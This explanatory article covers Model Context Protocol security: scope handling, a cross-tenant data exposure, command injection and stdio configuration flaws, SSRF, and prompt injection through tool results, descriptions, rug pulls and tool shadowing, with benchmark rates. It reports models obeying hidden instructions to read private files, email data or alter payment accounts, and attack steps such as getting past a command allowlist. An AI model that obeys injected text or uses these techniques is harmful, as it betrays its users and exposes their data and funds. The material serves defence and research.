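A 401 means the token is missing or invalid, while a 403 means the token is valid but does not permit the operation. After a 403, the client adds `invoices:delete` to the scopes it had already requested, sends the accountant through authorisation again and repeats the call. This process is called step-up authorisation, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that it has been familiar in OAuth deployments for years. The client should stop retrying after a few attempts, and the server should ask for all the scopes an operation needs in one response.

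The client adds scopes so that it does not lose permissions it needs for other work. The flow has no step for giving a scope back, so the token's permissions only grow. After one deletion in the morning, the accountant's assistant can delete invoices for as long as the authorisation lasts, including in the afternoon, when it reads a supplier's note that contains an instruction. Short-lived tokens do not fully solve this, since a client can renew them without another login. An authorisation server could grant a destructive scope only for a short period, but an operator has to set that up.

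Scopes are also coarse. The NSA describes a GitHub MCP server with blanket access to act for the user in both private and public repositories, when access to a single repository would have been enough. A scope such as `invoices:delete` does not restrict whose invoices the caller may delete. The Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's scopes without any authorisation logic on the server as a common mistake.

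The NSA's broader complaint is that MCP offers no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so components cannot verify one another's access boundaries. (Role-based access control assigns people to roles such as "auditor" and gives each role its rights.) The complaint predates the July revision, which removed the connection's startup step and still defines no roles. It is only partly persuasive, because a client that announced its own role would prove nothing, and a signed token is a better place for that statement. The complaint is stronger on vocabulary. Each server names its own scopes, so a company that wants "auditors may read and never delete" to hold across twenty servers has to translate the rule twenty times.

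### Letting the employer decide

Ordinarily, each user approves each connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says this is ideal for consumer applications but creates security gaps in companies, where the data belongs to the employer. The Agentic AI Foundation says asking each employee to consent to outside applications is the wrong model.

The extension moves the access decision to the company's identity provider, the service where employees already log in. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the provider signs a short-lived statement that this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server. The client exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token without opening a browser window. An administrator can see which servers staff use and withdraw access to any of them for everybody.

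*Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), by WorkOS, which sells login services, reports that the extension became stable in June 2026 and that Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic has built it into Claude. The extension is based on a draft OAuth standard, so details may change.

The signed statement covers the user, the client and the service, but not individual invoices, which remain the server's responsibility. It also concentrates risk, because a wrong policy now opens a server to the whole workforce, and employees no longer see a consent page where they might have noticed something odd.

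### Asana, June 2025

On 4 June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in its MCP server and took the server offline, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). No outsider had attacked the server, but the bug could have shown its users information that belonged to other organisations.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files, limited to what the MCP user had permission to access. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks, but Asana's own notice called the exposure only potential. The number of people who saw another company's data is not known.

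On 5 June, Asana described the interruption as maintenance, and it first mentioned a bug on 16 June, according to status updates preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server came back online on 17 June.

The callers had valid accounts and nobody needed to steal a token. A login check, an audience check and a correct scope would all have passed, because the failure lay between the customers' data. For services that many organisations share, the principle behind the user-keyed handle extends to every record:

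```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices
WHERE id = :id_from_the_model
  AND company_id = :company_from_the_token
```

The model may ask for any invoice number. The second condition uses a value that neither the model nor the client can choose, so asking for another company's invoice returns nothing. Developers have to include this condition in every query or let the database apply it automatically.

Caching can expose one customer's data to another. Revision 2026-07-28 lets servers mark certain responses, including tool lists and file contents, as "public" or "private" to indicate whether shared gateways may store them. If a server marks one customer's file as public, a gateway could store it and serve it to the next customer.

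Asana has since replaced the server. Tokens for the second version work only with the MCP server, so a stolen token won't work on Asana's other interfaces. This audience separation is sound, but it protects against a different failure from the one in 2025.

### Which duties belong to whom

A protocol can specify what messages contain and which requests a compliant program must refuse, but it cannot determine who owns an invoice. For revision 2026-07-28, the work divides as follows.

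| Failure | What the protocol lays down | What developers and operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy acts for a stranger's client | Consent for each client before forwarding | Build the consent page and tie the approval to the browser |
| A token works at the wrong service | Clients name the target, and servers reject other audiences | Run the check, and choose an authorisation server that honours the parameter |
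| Someone else uses a state handle | Possession of a handle does not count as authentication | Create random handles and store state under the verified user |
| Header and body disagree | The server rejects the request | Decode headers at the gateway, and keep old servers from behind it |
| A token can do too much | A standard way to ask for further scopes | Define narrow scopes and end the broad ones |
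| One customer sees another's data | No rule on how to separate stored records | Check ownership on every access |

Even the middle column consists of instructions to programmers, and a server that ignores them can still appear to handle ordinary calls correctly. Customers can test for some of these failures before they connect a server to anything valuable. They can check whether the server refuses a token issued for another service, send a request whose header and body differ, and open two trial accounts to see whether one can fetch the other's records by number.

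## How can a tool call end with commands running on someone's machine?

The invoice server can check the accountant's token, the token's audience and her right to each record, and still run a command that an attacker wrote. The command normally runs with all the rights of the software that started it, so it could read the accountant's files and saved keys on her laptop, or the credentials a shared server uses for every customer.

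The attacker's text can arrive in a tool argument, in the configuration that starts a local server, in a login address that the client opens, or in a web request to a test tool on a developer's machine.

### Arguments that become commands

Many tools are thin wrappers around programs that already exist. The quickest way to write one is to assemble a command line as text and pass it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This Python function, which an MCP server might offer as a tool, counts the lines in a monthly report:

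```python
def count_lines(report: str) -> str:
    result = subprocess.run(
        f"wc -l /srv/reports/{report}",
        shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

If the model supplies `march.txt`, the function counts the file's lines, as its author intended. If the model supplies `march.txt; echo hello`, the shell also prints "hello", because a semicolon ends one shell command and starts another. A command to copy or delete files would run the same way.

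The flaw can do harm even on the accountant's laptop, where she is the only caller and could type the same command herself. The model writes the argument, and a note in a supplier's invoice can influence what it writes. The supplier could then run commands on a laptop where he has no account.

The repaired version starts the program without a shell and accepts only known names:

```python
REPORTS = {
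    "march": "/srv/reports/march.txt",
    "april": "/srv/reports/april.txt",
}

def count_lines(report: str) -> str:
    if report not in REPORTS:
        raise ValueError("Unknown report")
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["wc", "-l", REPORTS[report]],
        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
    return result.stdout
```

The command is now a list, so Python starts `wc` directly and a semicolon in an argument is an ordinary character. The dictionary is an allowlist, a fixed set of permitted values, and the function looks up the path itself.

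The argument list alone would not make the tool safe. A value containing `../` could lead out of the reports folder to any file the server can read, a flaw known as path traversal. If the tool passes the model's text on unchanged, the program could treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some programs have options that run other programs.

If new reports arrive every day, a fixed list is impractical. The server can instead work out where the requested file really is and refuse anything outside the folder:

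```python
ROOT = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()

def safe_path(name: str) -> Path:
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("Outside the reports folder")
    return path
```

`resolve()` has to run before the comparison because it follows any `..` and any symbolic link (a file that points to another location). A plain check that the path begins with `/srv/reports` would also accept a neighbouring folder called `/srv/reports-old`.

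Databases have the same weakness, as the SQL injection flaw in the Apache Doris server showed. The standard fix is to send the query and its values to the database separately, so that the database never treats a value as an instruction. Table and column names cannbe sent this way, so a server that lets the model choose them needs an allowlist of permitted names.

A tool's schema can list the permitted values, which helps the model choose a valid one but doesn't protect the server, because a caller who writes the request by hand can send any value.

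### The command that starts a local server

A local server begins as an entry in the host's configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoices": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["/opt/ledger/invoice_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs `command` with `args` and exchanges MCP messages with the new process. MCP's software development kits (SDKs) do the same for any developer who fills in these two fields. When the accountant writes the entry, the host runs the command she chose. The danger is that someone else who can write the entry can choose the command instead.

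In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described many applications in which someone other than the machine's owner could supply the command that starts an MCP server. The security company's researchers first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source tool that lets users configure their own server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They entered a command that did not start an MCP server. The application returned an error, but the command had already run, because a client must start a program to find out whether it is an MCP server.

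OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several cases, including one at Letta, a platform for building AI agents. Letta's settings page offered only network connections, but the server behind it also accepted stdio. The researchers intercepted the page's "Test connection" request, changed the connection type to stdio and ran commands on Letta's production servers. Checking the connection type on the server would have prevented this.

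LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach its web page obtain a session token and add a stdio server without logging in. The researchers found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. They reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already guarded against this by permitting only certain commands and stripping special characters from their arguments. One permitted command was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and has an option for running any other command. The researchers used that option to get past the filter in one step. An allowlist of program names protects very little if it includes a program that can start others, as `python`, `node` and `npx` all can. The list has to specify the allowed arguments as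 well.

In the code editor Windsurf, the AI agent could write to the configuration file. The victim copied a prompt from an attacker's website, but when Windsurf requested the site, the site returned different text containing an instruction. The agent then added a new server entry to the file, and Windsurf immediately ran the command in that entry. OX calls this flaw, CVE-2026-30615, "zero-click", although the victim had to visit the site and use the prompt.

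The safest design for a shared web application is to let users choose a server by name from a list written by the operator, or to turn stdio off. Either measure would stop users of a desktop application from adding local servers, so a desktop application has to prevent agents from changing its server configuration file without the user noticing.

### Is this a flaw in MCP?

OX Security attributes all of these cases to one design flaw in MCP, present in Anthropic's official SDKs for every supported language. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, the company counted more than 200 open-source projects, 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

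The 200,000 figure in the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* is an extrapolation from a scan that found 7,000 servers on public addresses with stdio active. Neither number measures how many installations let an outsider choose the command, which the attack requires. The download figure includes every developer who writes the command into the program and never exposes it.

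The confirmed cases are better evidence. OX ran commands on six production platforms and made more than 30 disclosures. Its vulnerability table has ten entries, two of which share a CVE number, and marks LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched.

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. According to ITPro, the company did not accept the report as a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX reports that Anthropic considers the stdio model a secure default and checking the input the developer's job. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters.

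There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. The stdio transport exists to start programs, and a program that starts other programs cannot determine from a command alone whether it is harmful. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) compares this to a web server. An administrator could configure one to erase a disk whenever a page loads, and nobody would blame the web's protocol. OX's own results also support Anthropic on code editors. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but says that only Windsurf could be exploited without any user interaction.

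The permission argument fails for Letta and LangFlow because their operators never approved the commands, and the person who supplied them did not own the machine. OX adds that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover the danger, since the SDK's interface contains no warning. That seems right, because the word "server" in a configuration form suggests an address, and a developer who adds the form to a web page may not realise that it accepts commands.

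OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands from a predefined list, or at least require the developer to set a flag with "unsafe" in its name before running any other command. A built-in list of program names would have the same problem that Flowise had. The flag would force a developer to notice the decision and give code reviewers something to search for, though it would not block an attack. It takes one line of code, which makes Anthropic's refusal hard to justify even if Anthropic is right that the vulnerable code belongs to the applications.

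### A login address that reaches a shell

A user can also run an attacker's command by connecting to a remote server. `mcp-remote` is a small program that lets hosts which can only start local servers connect to remote ones. The host starts it as a local server, and it relays messages over the network. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes CVE-2025-6514, in which a malicious server took over the user's machine during login:

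1. The user adds the remote server's address to the host's configuration, and the host starts `mcp-remote`.
2. The server refuses the first request. `mcp-remote` then fetches the server's login metadata, which names the page where the user should log in.
3. `mcp-remote` passes that address to a code library that opens web pages in the browser.
4. On Windows, the library writes the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, and runs it.
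5. PowerShell evaluates part of the address as a command.

This all happens before the user has called a tool. On Windows, JFrog gained full control over the commands. On macOS and Linux, where the library does not use a shell, a malicious server could start programs but had little control over their arguments. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw by replacing a legitimate server's responses if the user connected to it without encryption.

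OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS 3.1, the standard severity scale. The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

The security guidance for revision 2026-07-28 requires clients to accept only `https` login addresses, with `http` allowed for local development, and forbids them to open any address through a shell. JFrog's experiments show why both rules are necessary. PowerShell evaluated commands even inside an ordinary-looking `http` address, so a client that only checked how the address began would still have been vulnerable. On macOS and Linux, an address beginning with `file:` could start a program without a shell, so clients also need to check the address type.

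### Developer tools that accept any caller

MCP Inspector is a tool from the MCP project for testing servers. It has a web page for the developer and a proxy, a background program that connects to the server under test. For local servers, the proxy runs the command that the page sends. Versions below 0.14.1 did not check who sent the command.

Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* shows that a single web request to the Inspector's proxy could run a command. Anyone on the same network could send that request. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) reports for the security company Oligo that a website could send it too. When a developer visits a malicious page, the page's code runs in a browser on the developer's machine, behind the firewall, and can reach programs there. Oligo also reported that the Inspector was vulnerable to DNS rebinding.

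The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a score of 9.4 on CVSS version 4.0 (OSV, *CVE-2025-49596*, 2025). The `mcp-remote` score uses an older version of the scale, so the difference between the two scores means little. Tenable sent Anthropic the details on 26 March 2025, and the fix came out in version 0.14.1 on 13 June. Tenable reported that the tool had more than 38,000 downloads a week.

NIST's National Vulnerability Database classifies this flaw as missing authentication (CWE-306), although its effect is command execution. Requiring authentication would have stopped the attack, whereas the flaw in `mcp-remote` came from how the program handled text. A developer tool that can start programs should require a secret with every request, listen only on the loopback address, and check the `Origin` header.

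The Inspector still had a security flaw after it added authentication. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* lists a flaw in which an untrusted server could answer the Inspector with a crafted redirect that placed a script in the Inspector's own page. The script could then use the built-in proxy to run commands. Version 0.16.6 tightened the handling of addresses. Other developers have repeated the original mistake. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) recorded a flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, in MCPJam inspector, a separate testing tool. Versions up to 1.4.2 let an attacker run code by sending a crafted web request.

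### Requests from inside the network

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), a program sends requests on an attacker's behalf. SSRF alone doesn't run commands, but the requests can reach internal services that accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, such as an unpatched MCP Inspector.

In one form of SSRF, a malicious server can put an internal address in any of the metadata fields that the client follows during login. If the client runs in a company's data centre, the request comes from inside the company's network.

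The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns above all about `169.254.169.254`, an address where the large cloud providers give each virtual machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials. If the client requests this address, it may pass part of the response back to the attacker in an error message. A request can also change something on an internal service, even if the attacker sees no response, because the client sends data to the token address as well as reading from it.

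Attackers can get around a simple block on private and reserved addresses. They can write an address in an unusual notation that a custom filter does not recognise, supply a public address that redirects to an internal one, or change where a domain name points after the client checks it and before the client connects. The guidance therefore advises clients to check every redirect and to consider reusing the network address they checked. For clients that run on servers, it also suggests an egress proxy, a gateway for outgoing traffic that refuses all requests to internal destinations.

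A strict block can break legitimate logins, because a company may run its own authorisation server on a private address and need an exception for that server. The guidance therefore leaves the choice of protections to the operator.

The other form of SSRF uses an ordinary tool argument. Suppose the invoice server offers a tool `import_receipt` that downloads a receipt from a web address. Text hidden in an email gets the model to supply the address of an internal payroll page. The server downloads the page and returns it as the tool's result, and the model can then copy the payroll data into its next call. This form can expose more than the login-based form because the tool is designed to return what it fetches.

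Here the tool's developer usually knows which destinations make sense. If receipts always come from two storage services, the server can accept only those two hosts. A general web-browsing tool has no such list, so it needs the same address checks and egress proxy as a client.

### How common are injection flaws?

The known cases don't show how common injection is. Calculating a rate from OX's six production platforms would require the number of platforms it tried, and its researchers specifically looked for applications that accept a server configuration. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that OX later analyzed more than 15,000 MCP servers and found security shortcomings. That sample is much larger, but "security shortcomings" covers more than injection.

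An estimate of how many servers have exploitable flaws depends as much on the method as on the sample. A program that searches source code for shell calls can examine thousands of servers, but it also counts calls that run only fixed text, so its figure will tend to be too high. Sending test input to live servers shows whether a flaw works, but it may damage those servers. It also misses servers that outsiders can't reach, so it provides little information about local ones.

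There is better evidence on how many people can reach a flaw. Zhou and colleagues found that roughly 40% of remote servers accept anonymous callers. If a tool on one of these servers has an injection flaw, anyone on the internet can exploit it without having an account or deceiving a model.

### Showing the command before it runs

Some hosts let a user install a local server with one click, for instance from a link on a web page. The link contains the start-up command, so without a warning the user would run a program she has never seen. Under the guidance for revision 2026-07-28, a client with this feature must show the exact, full command, including all arguments. It must also warn that the step is potentially dangerous, ask for approval and allow the user to cancel. The guidance recommends highlighting suspicious parts, such as commands that ask for administrator rights or touch the folder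 where login keys are stored.

The rule against shortening commands matters because a long command can start with something familiar and hide the harmful part at the end. But the accountant may not know what a command does even when she can read all of it. The command also names a program without showing its contents. If she approves `npx invoice-helper`, she has approved whatever the publisher has put in the package, and the publisher may later change it. A stricter entry would name an exact version.

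The rule covers one-click installation. It would not have helped Letta, where the attacker sent the command straight to a server and no user was watching. The same warning would have been useful in Windsurf before the editor started a server for the first time, because the user did not see the change to the file.

### Running the server in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. The guidance recommends one for local servers but does not require it. For the report-counting tool, the host's configuration could start the server in a container, a common type of sandbox, with a command like this:

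```bash
docker run -i --rm --read-only --network none \
  --cap-drop ALL --user 1000 \
  -v /srv/reports:/srv/reports:ro \
  ledger/report-counter:1.4
```

`-i` keeps standard input open, which the stdio transport needs. `--read-only` stops the server from changing the container's own files, and `--network none` stops it from using the network. `--cap-drop ALL` and `--user 1000` remove administrative powers. The `-v` line gives the server read-only access to one folder on the laptop. If the server still had the semicolon flaw, an injected command could read the reports, but it could not open the accountant's saved keys or send anything to an outside address.

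The invoice server would be harder to confine, because it needs the network to reach the database and a credential to log in. An injected command inside its sandbox could use both. The operator can reduce the possible damage, but not eliminate it, by limiting the connection to the database's address and giving the server an account that can only read invoices. A sandbox doesn't prevent harm done through the tool's normal functions, such as deleting an invoice with a valid call.

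The server's results leave the sandbox by design, so a compromised server that can't reach the network can still return text that steers the model towards another tool, such as one that can send email. Containers also share the operating system kernel with the machine they run on, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. The guidance advises keeping the sandboxing software up to date.

Sandboxing the server does not protect the client. The `mcp-remote` attack happened in the client as it opened a browser window, outside any container that held a server. OX recommends running the whole MCP-enabled service in a sandbox, which suits a platform such as LangFlow, where the application under attack also starts the servers. Sandboxing is harder on a laptop, because a code editor needs access to the developer's files and programs.

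## Why do models follow instructions hidden in tool descriptions and results, and what stops them?

Sandboxing a server does not stop the text it returns from reaching the model. Suppose a supplier writes in an invoice's notes field that the assistant should email the customer list to an outside address. The server and client both pass the note on correctly, and the model may then propose the email, even though no component has a programming error that a developer could fix.

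### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

A host uses special markers to show the model where the developer's rules, the user's request and a tool's result begin. But the markers are in the same sequence of text as the content they label, and the model learned what they mean from training examples. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than a tool result, and no separate program enforces this preference.

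When a database receives a query separately from its values, it fixes the command before it reads the values. A language model has no such stage and computes each next word from everything it has read so far, including the supplier's note.

Even a perfect marker wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people ask agents to act on what they read. If the accountant says "deal with this supplier's email", she wants the assistant to follow some of the email's instructions, but she hasn't said which. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, sorted tasks by how much the user left open. In its banking tasks, attacks on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, so these figures are rough. Still, a specific request such as "pay invoice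 4471 to the account on file" leaves an attacker much less room to interfere than "deal with this".

Without tools, a successful injection produces a misleading summary, which the accountant can check against the document. If the assistant has tools, it may send the email before she reads anything. The result of that tool call also becomes part of the model's input, so one injected instruction can shape several later steps.

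### Instructions in a tool's results

An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice note, a support ticket or a web page without running a server. An attacker who runs a malicious server can also write the whole tool result and make it look like something else.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these routes in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They altered 304 working tools from a public MCP platform to make 405 attack tools, ran 2,000 attacks on ten models, and then checked whether files or processes on the test machine had changed. Across all attack types, the average success rate was 40.35%. The rate was 20% when a legitimate tool retrieved a poisoned document, 45.69% when a malicious tool's result was disguised as a message from the user, and 39.21% when a fake error message called for an extra step.

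The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Five of the ten never followed the poisoned document, while DeepSeek-V3.1 followed it in 75% of cases. GPT-4o-mini followed the false user message 91.80% of the time and GPT-5 only 0.33%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are out of date.

### Instructions in a description or schema

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction in a tool's description. The host loads descriptions before the user asks anything, so a poisoned tool can influence the model without being called. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to read a private file before any file operation. When a user later asks for a new folder, the model may first read that file with a legitimate file tool.

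*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions hidden in tool descriptions, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each of 1,348 cases, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which calls it proposed. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks mostly failed because the model ignored the instruction, which is less reassuring than a refusal because a differently worded description might work.

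The 36.5% understates how often models were manipulated. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers counted as a failure because a user might notice. However, the test stopped at the proposed call, which a host could still have blocked.

Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for poisoned tool results, into tool descriptions. On one model, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the team's own attacks. A command in a fresh result stands out because it is the latest thing the model has read. In a list of descriptions, nothing prompts the model to act on the same command, so the attacker has to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. A model can therefore resist attacks through one entry point but not another. GPT-5 was almost never deceived by the false user in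 the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it followed instructions in descriptions 48.85% of the time.

The data only partly support both teams' conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate against the small model Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was safer than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was safer than the 32-billion one. In the MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 completed 84.33% of its tasks under attack, close to the top, but its attack success rate was below average.

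An attacker can also add an unnecessary parameter to a tool's schema, and the model fills it in. This was the most successful single technique in the MCP Security Bench, with a 76.5% success rate. The parameter in the paper's example is only for the language model's name, which few models would have reason to protect, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models would leak secrets this way. But the same kind of parameter can carry the contents of a file that a poisoned description has told the model to read.

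### A description that changes after approval

In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool, then changes the tool's description or behaviour after the user approves it. The attack works when the host ties approval to the tool's name and loads whatever description the server sends next time.

The February 2026 version of *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran each of 17 attacks 15 times on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. The rug pull succeeded in 93.3% of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor and in 73.3% on OpenAI's platform. Poisoning a tool from the start succeeded every time on all three. Fifteen successes in fifteen runs could still occur with a true success rate of about 80%. The runs also repeat one version of each attack, so they don't show how a host would handle different wording.

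### One server that steers another's tool

All the servers a user connects share one model, so a tool description from one server can change how the model uses another server's tool. This is called tool shadowing. The currency converter's description might state that payments made with the invoice server need a different account number. When the accountant asks for a payment, the model calls the tool she expects but enters the attacker's account number.

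In the MCPTox cases, the most successful attacks altered an argument of a call the user wanted, and they worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call an additional tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when an ordinary request triggered them. An altered call is harder for a model or a person to notice because the tool and the purpose are both right. Yang and colleagues found that shadowing succeeded 53.3% of the time on OpenAI's platform, 20% on Claude Desktop and 6.7% on Cursor.

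A malicious server can also imitate the name of another server's tool, for example by offering `find_invoices_v1` when the genuine tool is `find_invoices`. Yang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for imitated tool names on all three hosts, while Zhang and colleagues report only 14.62%, but the two tests define success differently. Yang's MCPSecBench counts any violation of its security rules. In Zhang's MCP Security Bench, the model had to choose the imitation and then obey a fake error message that led to damage.

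A host can prevent some confusion by tying each tool to its server, so that a call to the ledger's `find_invoices` can never reach another server. The model still chooses between similar names by reading them, and a user who sees only the short name in a dialog can't tell the tools apart.

### Does MCP make injection worse?

Prompt injection already affected tool-calling agents before MCP existed. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tried to isolate the protocol's contribution by running 847 attack scenarios with the same tools and the same injected text, once through MCP and once through direct function calls. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. The gap was largest for attacks that passed from one server to another, at 19.7% without MCP and 61.3% with it. With one malicious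 server among five, the success rate reached 78.3%.

The researchers blame the lack of boundaries between servers. That explains why adding servers helps the attacker, but an ordinary agent with several functions also gives one model all their output. The experiment doesn't show which part of MCP produces the remaining difference. They analysed the specification from late 2024, and the experiment needs repeating with current models and the July 2026 revision.

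The design of the host application also affects whether these attacks succeed. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven host applications against four poisoned tools in November 2025. The tools tried to read private files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet. Of the 28 combinations, the researchers rated 16 safe, 7 partly successful for the attacker and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four of its tests, while Claude Desktop was safe in three.

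One study argues that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because most of the hosts it tested ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and produced different results. But Cursor, which performed worst, ran with its default selection of models, so the experiment can't separate the editor's weaknesses from the models'. Several of the safe results also came from the model refusing rather than from any check in the host, and that protection can disappear when a user switches models.

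The results for Claude Desktop also differ from those of Yang and colleagues, who got a poisoned description past it in every run. Different requests can easily produce this conflict, because a model that refuses to read a login key may follow an instruction that looks like ordinary record-keeping. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that a host is immune to tool poisoning in general.

### Injection rates in 2026

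The best models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public competition in which people try to inject instructions into agents through the content the agents process. Gray Swan built the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and the large model developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in one round, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

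Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report that accompanies the model, gives newer results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios.

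TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, files, web pages and tool responses succeeded 3.77% of the time.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the attacker's goal. It tested agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. Some injections had a fixed goal regardless of the user's request, while others had a goal close to the user's task, such as performing the right operation with a wrong value.

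| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, fixed goal, one attempt | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, nearby goal with an incorrect outcome, one attempt | 3.4% | 13.7% |
| The same, three attempts | 7.5% | 32.4% |
| AgentDojo, nearby goal with a harmful outcome, three attempts | 2.8% | 5.7% |

The two models look equally safe on fixed goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as the other model on goals near the user's task. This agrees with the earlier MCPTox result that altered arguments work best. Goals near the user's task are the ones that matter for an invoice system, because a thief wants to change one number in an otherwise ordinary payment.

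*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, still found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, though it included older models such as Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was compromised in 12.6% of attacked runs, less often than GPT-5 (26.3%) but more often than the older, smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

Whether an injected instruction succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 injection attempts against a restricted coding agent failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

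Buyers can't easily compare companies because each publishes different tests. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection rates for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

### How a small rate grows with repetition

An attacker can repeat the attack by sending many poisoned invoices. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

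The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured figures to compare with this formula. One strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts are independent, the formula gives the attacker a 1 − 0.953^10 = 38.2% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99.2% chance in 100.

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
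| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts because the attempts are not independent. Attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and still fail after a hundred tries in others, so repeated failure suggests a hard case. The formula therefore overestimates the risk to a single target, but 63% is still far above 4.7%, and a safety claim based on single attempts will mislead.

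Successes don't level off in this way when an attacker sends the same invoice to many firms. At the 0.2% success rate measured for a single attempt against Opus 5, about 20 attacks would succeed across 10,000 firms with similar assistants. A real attacker may succeed less often than Gray Swan's attacks did, but needs only one valuable victim.

### Scanning and pinning descriptions

Tool descriptions are short and arrive before any call, so a host can check them for suspicious wording, such as references to private files or claims of priority over other tools. Of the seven hosts that Huang and colleagues tested, five had no such check and two had a partial one.

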